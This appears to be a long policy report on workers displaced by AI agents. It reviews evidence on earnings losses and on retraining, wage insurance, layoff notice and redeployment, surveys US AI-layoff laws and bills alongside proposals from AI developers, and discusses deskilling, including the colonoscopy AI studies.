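Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed individual workers as well as places. After 2010, the hard-hit areas gained more jobs than they had lost, but many of the new jobs were poorly paid and went to young people starting work and to immigrants. The former factory workers' employment rate had mostly caught up by 2019, but they were more likely to have moved into lower-paid industries. They were also less likely than similar workers elsewhere to take a job in another area, contrary to what economists had expected. The highest earners nearly caught up with their counterparts elsewhere, while lower earners did worse.

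A city or country can therefore have plenty of jobs while the people who lost theirs remain worse off. This is a reason not to rely on total employment when judging whether workers have coped with AI.

Job losses from AI would probably do less damage to regions than the China shock did. In areas with many college graduates, the China shock caused no lasting fall in the employment rate, partly because people moved away. Office work is concentrated in areas like these, which have many kinds of employer. But averages can hide vulnerable workers. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimate that 6.1 million US workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt if they lose their jobs.

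### Losses when a machine takes over the work

Studies of automation are closer to the case of AI agents, and some report much smaller losses. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) examined Dutch companies that invested heavily in automation. Over five years, their existing workers lost wages equal to 9% of one year's earnings, mainly because they worked fewer days. Older workers lost more. An earlier version of the paper, *Automatic Reaction*, reports that benefits covered only part of the loss and that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs did.

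The 9% loss is an average over all existing staff, including those who stayed. If one worker in ten left because of the automation and these workers bore the entire loss, each would have lost 90% of a year's pay. The Dutch result and the 1.4 years found by Davis and von Wachter are therefore closer than they look. Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when companies invested in computers. An AI agent could resemble either kind of investment, depending on whether the employer uses it to replace people or to help them.

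Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They measured how much each occupation had changed using the skills that employers asked for in online job advertisements. Workers who lack the skills that new jobs in their old occupation require move to an occupation where they can use their existing skills but earn less. The claims handler might find that insurers still hire in her field, but only people who can configure and audit agents.

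Economists at Goldman Sachs compared workers who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking with people who lost jobs in other fields. They followed more than 20,000 people through two long-running federal surveys, according to the CHRO Association, an organization of human resources executives. Fortune (2026) reports that the workers from shrinking occupations took about a month longer to find a job and lost over 3% more in pay. Over the next decade, displaced workers' earnings grew nearly 10% more slowly than their peers', according to Futurism. Most of the harm therefore came from losing a job for any reason, and losing it to technology added a modest amount.

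People can also lose income without losing their job. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* reports that workers whose occupations shrank lost 2% to 5% of average cumulative earnings between 1986 and 2013, with larger losses for the lowest paid. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) linked patents to US workers' earnings and found that labor-saving inventions predicted lower earnings for all kinds of workers. Inventions that augmented labor did so mainly for older or highly paid workers, perhaps because a tool that helps beginners makes long experience less valuable.

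Agents are too new for anyone to have spent a decade tracking the workers they displaced. Existing research suggests that experienced office workers who lose their jobs to agents will, on average, earn less for years. Their earnings will probably fall less than steelworkers' did, unless many people lose their jobs at once or unemployment is high.

### The argument for support

The economic argument for transition support has four premises: some displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses, they cannot insure themselves against those losses, the people who gain from the agents do not bear the losses, and support costs less than the harm it prevents.

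There is strong evidence that long-serving workers suffer large losses when they are displaced, but only weak evidence that displaced workers in general do. Many people who lose a job soon find a comparable one, and helping all of them could waste money, which is a reason to direct support at those who need it. Wage insurance, for instance, pays part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one, so a worker who quickly returns to their previous pay costs the program nothing.

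Private insurance is unlikely to solve this problem. Employees who suspect that their department will be cut next would be the keenest to buy a policy, so the insurer would have to charge a high price, which would drive away everyone else. Many customers might also claim at the same time. Workers can save, and some have a partner with an income, but 1.4 years of earnings is more than most households could put aside as a precaution, and the claims handler had no reason to start saving for this fourteen years ago. Unemployment insurance covers the search for a job, but much of the loss in these studies comes from lower pay after the search is over.

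People who lose their jobs to AI agents may also share in the gains. If competition forces an insurer that automates claims handling to lower its premiums, drivers get most of the benefit, and a displaced claims handler may be one of them. But a slightly cheaper car policy does not make up for a lost career. Cheap imports had a similar pattern of gains and losses. According to Autor, Dorn and Hanson, many local areas appear to have ended up with lower real incomes, even under generous assumptions about how much shoppers saved.

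The least certain premise is that support costs less than the harm. Suppose the claims handler earned $50,000 a year and loses 1.4 years of earnings, or $70,000. A $7,000 retraining course would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by a tenth. Real programs have a mixed record, so a given course may not achieve that. Some of the loss may also be impossible to recover. Jacobson and colleagues concluded that much of it came from something in the old employment relationship that a new employer could not replace. Cash support spreads the loss among more people without having to reverse it. The payments themselves are transfers, so the cost to society is mainly the administration, the side effects of the taxes, and any work people put off because they can afford to search longer. Some of them will find a better job as a result.

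Whether support slows useful change depends on how a government pays for it. Suppose the insurer must pay $20,000 in severance for each dismissal. This would stop only those replacements that save the company less than $20,000 per worker. In those cases the agent is barely cheaper than the person, and the saving is well below the $70,000 that the claims handler would lose, so blocking the replacement would usually do little harm. However, a severance rule can also make employers more hesitant to hire. Withholding support can also slow change, by turning people against it. *Lessons from past policies to support displaced workers in era of AI* cites evidence that governments' failure to respond to earlier disruption helped right-wing populists gain support.

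### Fairness and the case for singling out AI

Another argument for support is fairness, which doesn't depend on costs and benefits. The claims handler did her job well, and may have helped to set up the agent by writing down how she decided difficult claims. She lost her job because of a change that benefits other people. If society allows the change because it is good overall, it seems wrong to leave a few people to bear most of the harm.

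One objection is that the same applies to someone who loses a job to imports, a recession or a merger. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the case for relying on general unemployment insurance, which already exists in every US state and responds to any kind of shock. The Goldman Sachs results support this, since people displaced by technology did only slightly worse than others who lost their jobs. A scheme reserved for people displaced by AI would also have to identify them, and the evidence on layoffs shows that even employers often can't say whether AI caused a cut.

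This objection is largely right about who should qualify, but it is less convincing about what help they need. If Braxton and Taska are right, a person whose occupation has changed needs new skills more than someone whose employer went bankrupt. A general program could allow for that by basing its help on what work the person can still find, regardless of why the last job ended.

### What the employer loses

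Abrupt dismissals can also hurt the employer and its customers. The claims handler knows that one repair shop bills twice for the same part and that a certain storm code in the system is usually wrong. Nobody wrote these things down, because she dealt with them as they came up. If she leaves six weeks after the agent starts, she will be gone before anyone discovers some of its mistakes, and her former colleagues may not recognize them as mistakes. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's reversal shows that a company can misjudge which jobs it still needs.

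Companies have an incentive to protect their own knowledge, but without public policy they may protect too little of it. Managers may not know what problems a claims handler catches until nobody is catching them, and customers bear part of the loss when a claim goes wrong. The argument supports only help that keeps workers' knowledge available, such as longer notice, a phased handover or a period in which the company can call people back. Unemployment benefits would not do this, and by making dismissals less painful they could encourage a company to act sooner.

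### Whether the problem is big enough to act on

AI has so far displaced only a small share of the workforce, and some data show no harm. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Washington research group EIG, found that between 2022 and early 2025 unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. Figures like these make a large new program for displaced workers look premature.

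Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* takes the opposite view, that uncertainty doesn't justify delay. This is more convincing for benefits that people receive only after losing a job than for a new training agency. Such benefits cost little if few jobs disappear, so a government can improve them without knowing what AI will do, whereas the agency costs money either way. Delay can also harm workers, because their losses are about twice as large when unemployment is high and a government can't easily build a support system during a recession. Even optimists have reason to prepare. The think tank Third Way expects AI, like electricity and computers before it, to cause disruption rather than permanent job loss, and transition support is meant to help workers through such disruption.

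One compromise is to agree on a plan now and activate it only if disruption becomes severe. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, an unsigned proposal, would introduce a tax after six months of job disruption at levels unseen since the Great Depression. That threshold seems much too high. The China shock never came close to it nationally, yet did lasting damage to many workers and towns.

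### Who should pay

People who disagree about who should pay often also disagree about what to pay for. Brookings notes that some current proposals would temporarily replace lost income, others would redistribute wealth, and others would discourage automation.

The case for charging employers is that they decide to replace people, know about it first and save the wages. An insurer that has to pay for notice and severance, for example, will take part of a claims handler's loss into account before it decides to replace her. However, an employer can avoid the charge by leaving posts empty when people quit. It also owes nothing to a graduate it never hired or a freelancer it stops using, since neither is dismissed from a job.

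A levy on AI developers could fund support for people who have no employer to provide it. Developers earn money from deployments across the economy, and the largest could probably afford the levy more easily than a small bookkeeping firm could. But a charge on sales would not be proportional to the harm. It would treat a company that uses an agent to replace its programmers the same as one that uses the agent to help them. Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to both companies, while a company that runs a free model on its own computers might pay nothing.

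Public funding covers the most people and doesn't require anyone to prove that AI took their job. Edwards proposes enrolling workers in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, when they apply for unemployment benefits. Equitable Growth wants stronger social insurance that would also help new entrants and underemployed people search for work or retrain. But employers dismiss people more readily when the public bears the cost. US unemployment insurance partly avoids this, because states fund it with a payroll tax that generally rises for employers with more layoffs.

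It makes sense to divide the cost of support according to what each payer can control. Only the employer can give the claims handler early warning and time to hand over her work, so it should pay for those. Public funding is a better fit for income support, health cover and retraining, because the graduate and the freelancer need them too. A levy on developers could help fund these, but the justification would be that developers can afford it, since nobody can reliably trace a particular lost job to a particular developer.

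## Transition support: which measures have worked

Researchers have evaluated most kinds of transition support, though nearly always on people who lost work to imports, recessions or factory closures. Wage insurance and training designed with employers who are hiring have good results, while general retraining has a mixed record. Most new US state laws on AI layoffs only require employers to report the layoffs, which gives governments more information about displacement but doesn't give displaced workers income or help moving into other work.

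### Advance notice and consultation

Notice gives people time to look for work while they still have a wage. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more employees to give sixty days' notice of certain plant closings and mass layoffs, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A mass layoff has to affect at least 50 people at one site, so an insurer that gives its car claims to an AI agent and dismisses a department of thirty does not have to give them federal notice. New York's rule covers smaller layoffs, starting at 25 full-time employees if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*.

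Some of the best evidence on layoff notice comes from Sweden, where many workers get a longer notice period once they turn 55. In *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency* (2025), Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues compared people laid off just before and just after turning 55. Those with longer notice spent less time out of work and moved to better-paid jobs. Employers lose some output, because people who know they are leaving tend to get less done.

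Advance notice of layoffs should work fairly well when AI agents replace workers, because a company usually tests an agent for months before relying on it and can foresee the job cuts. But notice doesn't help graduates who are never hired, and a company can stay below the thresholds for requiring notice by cutting a few jobs at a time.

Consultation goes further, because employers must discuss their plans before carrying them out. In the European Union, employers planning collective redundancies must already consult workers' representatives about ways to avoid or reduce them. In many countries, these representatives sit on a works council elected by employees. Stan reports that a revised EU directive will require consultation before such decisions and enforce this with financial penalties. The directive will bind employers only after member states write it into national law.

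There is little evidence that consultation changes much on average. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed research on works councils and workers' seats on company boards in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), and found that the effects on wages, job security and productivity ranged from zero to slightly positive. They think one reason is that the laws give workers little real authority. Still, workers' representatives can catch individual mistakes, as the union did at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

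### General retraining

In a general retraining program, the government pays for a course and the worker usually chooses the occupation. The largest US trial, reported in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017), gave discouraging results for this approach. It randomly assigned more than 30,000 job seekers in 28 areas to one of three levels of service from the federal workforce program: self-service job listings, listings and individual help from a career counselor, or both of these and money for training. Access to a counselor raised earnings over the next thirty months by about 7% to 20%, depending on the data source. Adding money for training made no detectable difference.

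The courses may still have helped. Many people without the program's training money found other ways to pay for a course, so the groups differed only somewhat in how much they trained. Thirty months is also a short follow-up for people who spent the first months in class. The trial also included low-income adults as well as people who had lost a job.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) gives a better picture of what retraining can do for displaced workers. It studies Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program that from 1962 to 2022 helped people who had lost work because of imports. The program paid for retraining and extended their unemployment benefits for up to three years, as long as they stayed in training. The Department of Labor had to approve aid for each group of laid-off workers, and some of its investigators were much more lenient than others. Hyman used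 the fact that cases reached investigators more or less at random, so workers whose case went to a lenient investigator were more likely to get help but otherwise resembled workers whose case went to a strict one.

Hyman found that approval for TAA raised a worker's total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain shrank and had disappeared by the end of the decade. An official evaluation in 2012 had found that TAA participants earned less than similar unemployed people who had not taken part. Hyman's estimate deserves more weight because it relies on differences between the investigators who handled workers' cases, and workers could not choose their investigator. People who sign up for a program, by contrast, may have worse prospects in ways that a researcher can't see. The program spent about $27,000 per participant between 2009 and 2022.

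Workers from occupations exposed to AI seem to gain from retraining. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, examined training funded by the federal workforce program from 2012 to 2024. They compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. For people from highly exposed occupations, training was associated with about $1,000 more in earnings per quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 more by 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI.

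An extra $12,000 a year would make up for much of what displaced workers lose, but the figure is probably too optimistic to plan around. People who choose to train may be more determined than those who don't, and the result above, which avoided that problem through random assignment, was disappointing. Employers were also short of workers in 2022, and hiring has since slowed. The August 2025 draft of the study, which covered more than 1.6 million periods of training, traced the positive returns to the years when labor markets were tightest.

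The draft also found that people who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than exposed workers who chose more general training, according to the abstract Marginal Revolution (2025) quoted under the same title. The latest abstract omits that figure but concludes that a large share of occupations are "AI-retrainable", meaning their workers can earn more by moving to work more exposed to AI.

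### Training designed with employers

Sectoral training programs pick an industry that is hiring, find out from employers which skills they need, and screen applicants for the ability and motivation to finish. They then teach skills that lead to a recognized certificate, and usually help with interviews and with practical problems such as childcare. Applicants don't need to have lost a job, so a graduate whom an insurer turned down could apply.

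*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomized trials of several such programs. Earnings after training rose by about 12% in the weakest program and by about a third in the strongest. These gains came mainly from better-paid jobs and less from higher employment. The results are therefore relevant to displaced workers, whose losses come largely from lower pay.

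The trials mostly involved low-wage workers, many of them young, for whom a certificate can lead to a different class of job. An experienced claims handler starts from a higher wage and may gain less. Screening helps explain the programs' success, but it also excludes many applicants. Some of the best-known programs teach office and computer support work, which AI agents may take over. Close contact with employers helps here, because a program that talks to them every few months should learn early if they stop hiring.

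### When the next job may not last

Retraining helps in the long run only if employers continue to need people in the new occupation. A metalworker who retrained as a nurse no longer faced competition from Chinese imports, but a claims handler who retrains as a bookkeeper may face competition from AI agents again. Ten years ago, many advisers recommended learning to code, and software development is now one of the occupations most exposed to AI.

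Suppose the claims handler could take a job paying $40,000 now, or first spend six months on a $7,000 course. Including lost wages, the course costs her $27,000. Afterward she earns $6,000 a year more than she would have without it. Let *p* be the chance each year that agents take over the occupation she trained for and permanently end that advantage. If she gets at least the first year's benefit, a rough estimate of her expected extra earnings is $6,000 / *p*, ignoring retirement and the lower value of money that arrives later.

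At an annual risk of 10%, the course has an expected gain of $60,000. She breaks even at about 22%, and at 30% she can expect to lose $7,000. A six-week course can be worth taking at a higher risk. If it costs $2,000 plus about $4,600 in lost wages, and raises her pay by only $3,000 a year, it breaks even at an annual risk of about 45%.

Nobody can estimate *p* reliably for a particular occupation, which is an argument for short courses, skills that several occupations use, and paid on-the-job training. Governments should also be willing to pay for a second course, because some people will lose the job they retrained for through no fault of their own.

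### Wage insurance

Wage insurance doesn't require anyone to predict which occupations will last. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it to workers aged 50 or over as an alternative to retraining. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total, and only if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year.

The claims handler would receive these amounts if she were over 50, had earned $50,000, and found a job before her unemployment benefits ran out.

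| New salary | Payment in first year | Payment in second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| $40,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The two years start when she begins the new job or when her unemployment benefits end, whichever comes first. If the benefits last 26 weeks and she takes the $40,000 job after a year, she has eighteen months of payments left and gets $7,500 instead of $10,000. She therefore has reason to hurry, because the payments make a modest job more attractive and she loses some of them if she waits too long.

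Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested whether people respond to this, using records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms that had applied for TAA. They compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. Other rules also change at 50, including those for disability benefits. To remove those effects, they subtracted the gap between the same age groups at firms whose applications the government had denied.

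Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years than workers just too young to qualify. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the payments themselves, than the younger group, which earned about $69,000 in total. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner, as eligible workers spent nearly four months less without a job. After four years, the younger group had caught up and was just as likely to be employed.

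The study found no sign that wage insurance lowered wages in people's new jobs, despite critics' worry that it encourages people to settle for bad jobs. It also found no sign that the scheme moved people out of declining industries, which supporters had hoped it would do. The scheme more than paid for itself, because people collected less in unemployment benefits and paid more in taxes.

That last result may not hold if many more people become eligible. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers didn't know who they were. If millions qualified, some would take jobs that other unemployed people would have found, and employers might offer lower pay, knowing the government would make up part of the difference.

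Details of the eligibility rules can also keep participation low. Canada tested a more generous subsidy of 75%, but workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few did. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting the new job, and few took part. Even the better-designed US scheme paid only about 30,000 people between 2009 and 2021, an average of $5,600 each.

Wage insurance is well suited to displacement by AI agents, but TAA's rules would need to change. The $50,000 earnings limit would exclude most programmers. TAA also had to establish why people had lost their jobs, and its investigators found it hard to separate the effects of imports from those of automation. Covering job losses from any cause would remove the need to do so. Nobody has shown how the scheme would affect people in their thirties, and it would still not help new graduates, who have no previous wage to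 insure.

Wage insurance also leaves much of the loss uncovered. If the claims handler loses $70,000 over her career, she can collect at most $10,000, although returning to work sooner should reduce the loss. Some workers would do better with a training course. Using records from Virginia, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues concluded in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (2021) that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, it seems sensible to let displaced workers choose between them.

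### Keeping people with the same employer

Short-time work lets a company cut hours instead of jobs. In Germany, the state replaces 60% of the take-home pay that workers lose when their hours fall, or 67% if they have children. Giupponi and Landais studied Italy's version in *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023), using differences in firms' eligibility. Firms that used the scheme cut hours per worker sharply and kept considerably more people on the payroll than they otherwise would have.

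Short-time work saved jobs worth keeping in temporary slumps, but when the problem persisted, it kept people at weak firms and made it harder for stronger ones to hire them. An insurer that has handed its claims processing to an AI agent won't need its claims handlers' old hours back next year. Ordinary short-time work would therefore only delay their dismissal, unless they used the free hours to prepare for another job.

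In April 2024, Germany introduced a benefit based on that idea, called *Qualifizierungsgeld*. It replaces pay at the same rates while employees train for new work with their current employer. The employer pays for the courses, and the benefit is available only if structural change threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the workforce. It suits workers affected by AI agents better than ordinary short-time work does, because it starts before anyone is dismissed and the employer has a particular job in mind for the trainee. It is too recent for anyone to know how the trainees' careers will turn out.

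Redeployment means moving people to other work in the same company, with or without public money. It lets workers keep their income while the company retains their knowledge. IKEA's largest store operator told Reuters in 2023 that it had trained 8,500 call center workers as interior design advisers while a chatbot took over about 47% of customers' inquiries. These are the company's own figures, and there is no comparison group to show what the workers would have earned elsewhere. IKEA also had a growing service to move them into, which many companies won't have.

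Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025) describes an August 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which service and manufacturing firms reported retraining workers more often than replacing them. But in one group of firms that planned to use AI, nearly a quarter expected to hire fewer people, which could leave fewer openings for beginners even if those firms retrain all their current staff.

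Governments can require employers to try redeploying workers before dismissing them. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities published in December 2025, an arbitration panel decided that a company had unlawfully dismissed a man after automating his mapping work with AI. Chinese law allows dismissal after a major unforeseen change in circumstances, but the panel decided that a company's own decision to adopt AI did not qualify. The authorities advised employers that automate jobs to offer the affected workers training or another post. A worker replaced by AI would have a much stronger case in Beijing than in most of the United States, where employers can generally dismiss workers for any lawful reason or none.

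### What is law and what is still a proposal

The table lists the main US measures directed at AI and jobs. The laws in force are mostly about disclosure, while the more expensive proposals are still bills.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff form | Asks whether automation contributed to a mass layoff | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Requires employers to disclose whether a mass layoff is related to AI | In force since October 1, 2026 |
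| California SB 951 | Requires details of the jobs and tasks that AI replaces in a mass layoff | Signed September 30, 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Would require yearly reports on jobs lost, gained and left unfilled because of AI | Passed by the legislature; unsigned in late August 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI layoffs | Bills in both houses of Congress |
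| Investing in American Workers Act | Would give employers a tax incentive to train staff | Introduced December 2025 |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Would widen and lengthen unemployment benefits | Introduced October 23, 2026 |

New York's experience suggests that asking employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs does not reliably reveal it. The state's layoff notice form has a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and asks which technology. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none reported AI, according to the National Law Review. Over much the same period, employers across the country publicly blamed AI for tens of thousands of job cuts. Some of the New York layoffs probably did involve AI, and companies may be more willing to say so to investors than to a labor department. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer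 quoted in Giella (2026), *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, attributes the problem to vague rules and a lack of clear guidance.

California's law requires more detail in the notice when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must give the number, occupation and location of the jobs affected, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of system. The state will publish summaries every quarter. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), sets no starting date, so the law should take effect on January 1, 2027, although Giella gives July 2027.

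Outsiders will be able to check at least part of such a notice. But the employer decides whether AI was a substantial cause, and must report only if it lays off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site that employs at least 75. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law leaves the old thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged.

The legislature considered much stronger drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) summarizes. They would have required 90 days' notice for cuts of as few as 25 workers and given displaced workers at larger employers the first chance at other jobs in the company. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final law instead requires the state's employment department to report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 2028. It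 therefore does not make employers disclose reduced hiring, the form of displacement that the US payroll records show most clearly.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many jobs they had left unfilled because of AI, how many people they had displaced and how many jobs they had created. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) lists these requirements, along with a description of how people oversee the AI systems. Employers would still decide for themselves whether AI was the reason, but a yearly report is harder to avoid than a form required only for a mass layoff.

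Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would collect data on the number of jobs lost and on which workers companies retrain, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Warner's training bill would tie its tax incentive to recognized qualifications, according to an April release from his office (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). That would help workers who later have to change employers, because other companies can recognize what they have learned.

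In *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2026), the research organization GovAI counted six bills explicitly about AI and jobs in the year to mid-March 2026. The bills mostly cover data collection and training, including pilot projects. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. It also doubts that grants and pilots could grow fast enough if displacement accelerated. Both doubts seem justified. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had decades to develop and still reached only about 200,000 people annually after the 2008 financial crisis.

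*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would build on unemployment insurance by setting national minimum standards and covering more kinds of workers, which might help freelancers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with 26 weeks at most under the usual state rules. That trigger suits a general slump, but if agents displaced people in only a few occupations, such as claims handling, overall unemployment might stay far below 8.5% while those workers ran out of benefits.

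Many of the other recent bills would create training programs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Equitable Growth, a think tank, published five policy recommendations in November, but no legislature has adopted them as a package.

Singapore has gone further in paying people directly. Since April 2025, low- and middle-income residents who lose a job involuntarily can get up to S$6,000 over six months if they keep looking for work or train. Workers aged 40 and over can also get an allowance during long full-time courses. Employers with ten or more staff must tell the government about every retrenchment within five working days, whatever the cause. This rule would cover small layoffs that are exempt from the American notice laws.

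### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Companies that build AI agents have also published policy ideas. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) sorts policies by the severity of the disruption, starting with grants for on-the-job training. If job losses were moderate, governments could set up a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for people displaced by AI, or tax the computing power or text output of AI systems. For very rapid change, the list includes national funds that own stakes in AI. Anthropic presents these as ideas for research and doesn't commit to supporting them.

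OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would build a jobs platform and certify ten million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Its proposals in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) included a public wealth fund, trials of a shorter working week, and benefits that expand automatically when measures of displacement pass a set level. A displacement trigger could respond sooner than Wyden's unemployment threshold, but it would need a reliable measure of AI displacement, and New York's form has shown how difficult that is to get.

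OpenAI and Anthropic profit when employers buy agents, and public support for displaced workers makes those purchases easier to defend. Training in AI skills also produces future customers, so OpenAI's certificates are partly marketing. Anthropic's suggestion of a tax on AI output is more credible because the tax would cost it money, though suggesting a tax takes much less effort than campaigning for one. Under Anthropic's version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), it would also be hard to establish why people lost their jobs, as it was under the original program.

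## Deskilling: the loss of skills people once had

Workers who keep their jobs when an AI agent is introduced can still get worse at them. This counts as deskilling only if the cause is a lack of practice because a machine now does the work. For example, if the programmer at the ticket company takes longer to trace faults after leaving them to an agent, the cause may instead be that the code has become harder to follow.

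To show that deskilling has happened, researchers need to measure how well people do a task unaided, both before and after a machine takes it over. Showing that people do better with a tool than without it isn't enough, because employers buy tools to improve performance.

### Changed jobs, lower effort and obsolete skills

Sociologists often use "deskilling" to mean a change in jobs rather than in people. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that managers break skilled work into simple steps to control it more closely and hire cheaper workers. The ticket company would be doing this if it replaced its programmers with lower-paid staff who only answer the agent's approval prompts. The job would then need less skill, but the dismissed programmers would still have their skills when they left. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill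 Erosion*, use "skill erosion" for the loss within a person to avoid confusing the two.

People may also do worse without a tool because they make less effort. A doctor used to software that points out growths may look less carefully on days without it. A reminder from a colleague could fix that the same day, whereas a lost skill comes back only with practice. Both problems lower the doctor's results, so they are hard to tell apart in a study that records only results.

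Finally, people lose skills they no longer need. Drivers of automatic cars forget how to change gear by hand, and it rarely matters. McGuinness, Pouliakas and Redmond (2021) estimated from a European survey that 16% of adult workers in the EU are affected by technology that may make their skills obsolete, and found that these workers tended to gain new skills. A worker who has stopped using an old skill is therefore not necessarily less skilled overall.

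### How skills fade without practice

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), a research review by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, found that people lost more of a skill the longer they went without using it. The loss was greater for mental tasks than for physical ones, and greater for tasks that depend on accuracy than for those that depend on speed.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had experienced airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots who actively followed the flight while the automation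 flew tended to keep more of these mental skills. Manual skill can fade too, and *Flying the needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) linked weaker hand flying to a lack of recent practice.

People can forget how to do a task while still understanding what it is. An accountant may remember what it means to write off a company car but no longer know which figures to enter where. People can easily miss this loss because they can still follow a conversation about the work. They are especially likely to miss it in tasks that come up only once or twice a year.

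These findings are a reason to worry about agents, because agents mostly take over mental work that requires accuracy. A programmer who stops debugging will still be able to type, but may lose the ability to hold a long calculation in mind and notice which step is wrong.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes them. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

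*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

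*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The trial found no significant change between the first and last phases. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Review of past records | Trial planned in advance |
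| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| AI-assisted examinations per doctor | About 39 | About 181 (experienced) or 93 (less experienced) |
| Timing of the later unaided examinations | While doctors still used AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided rate, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
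| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76–1.12); less experienced: 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

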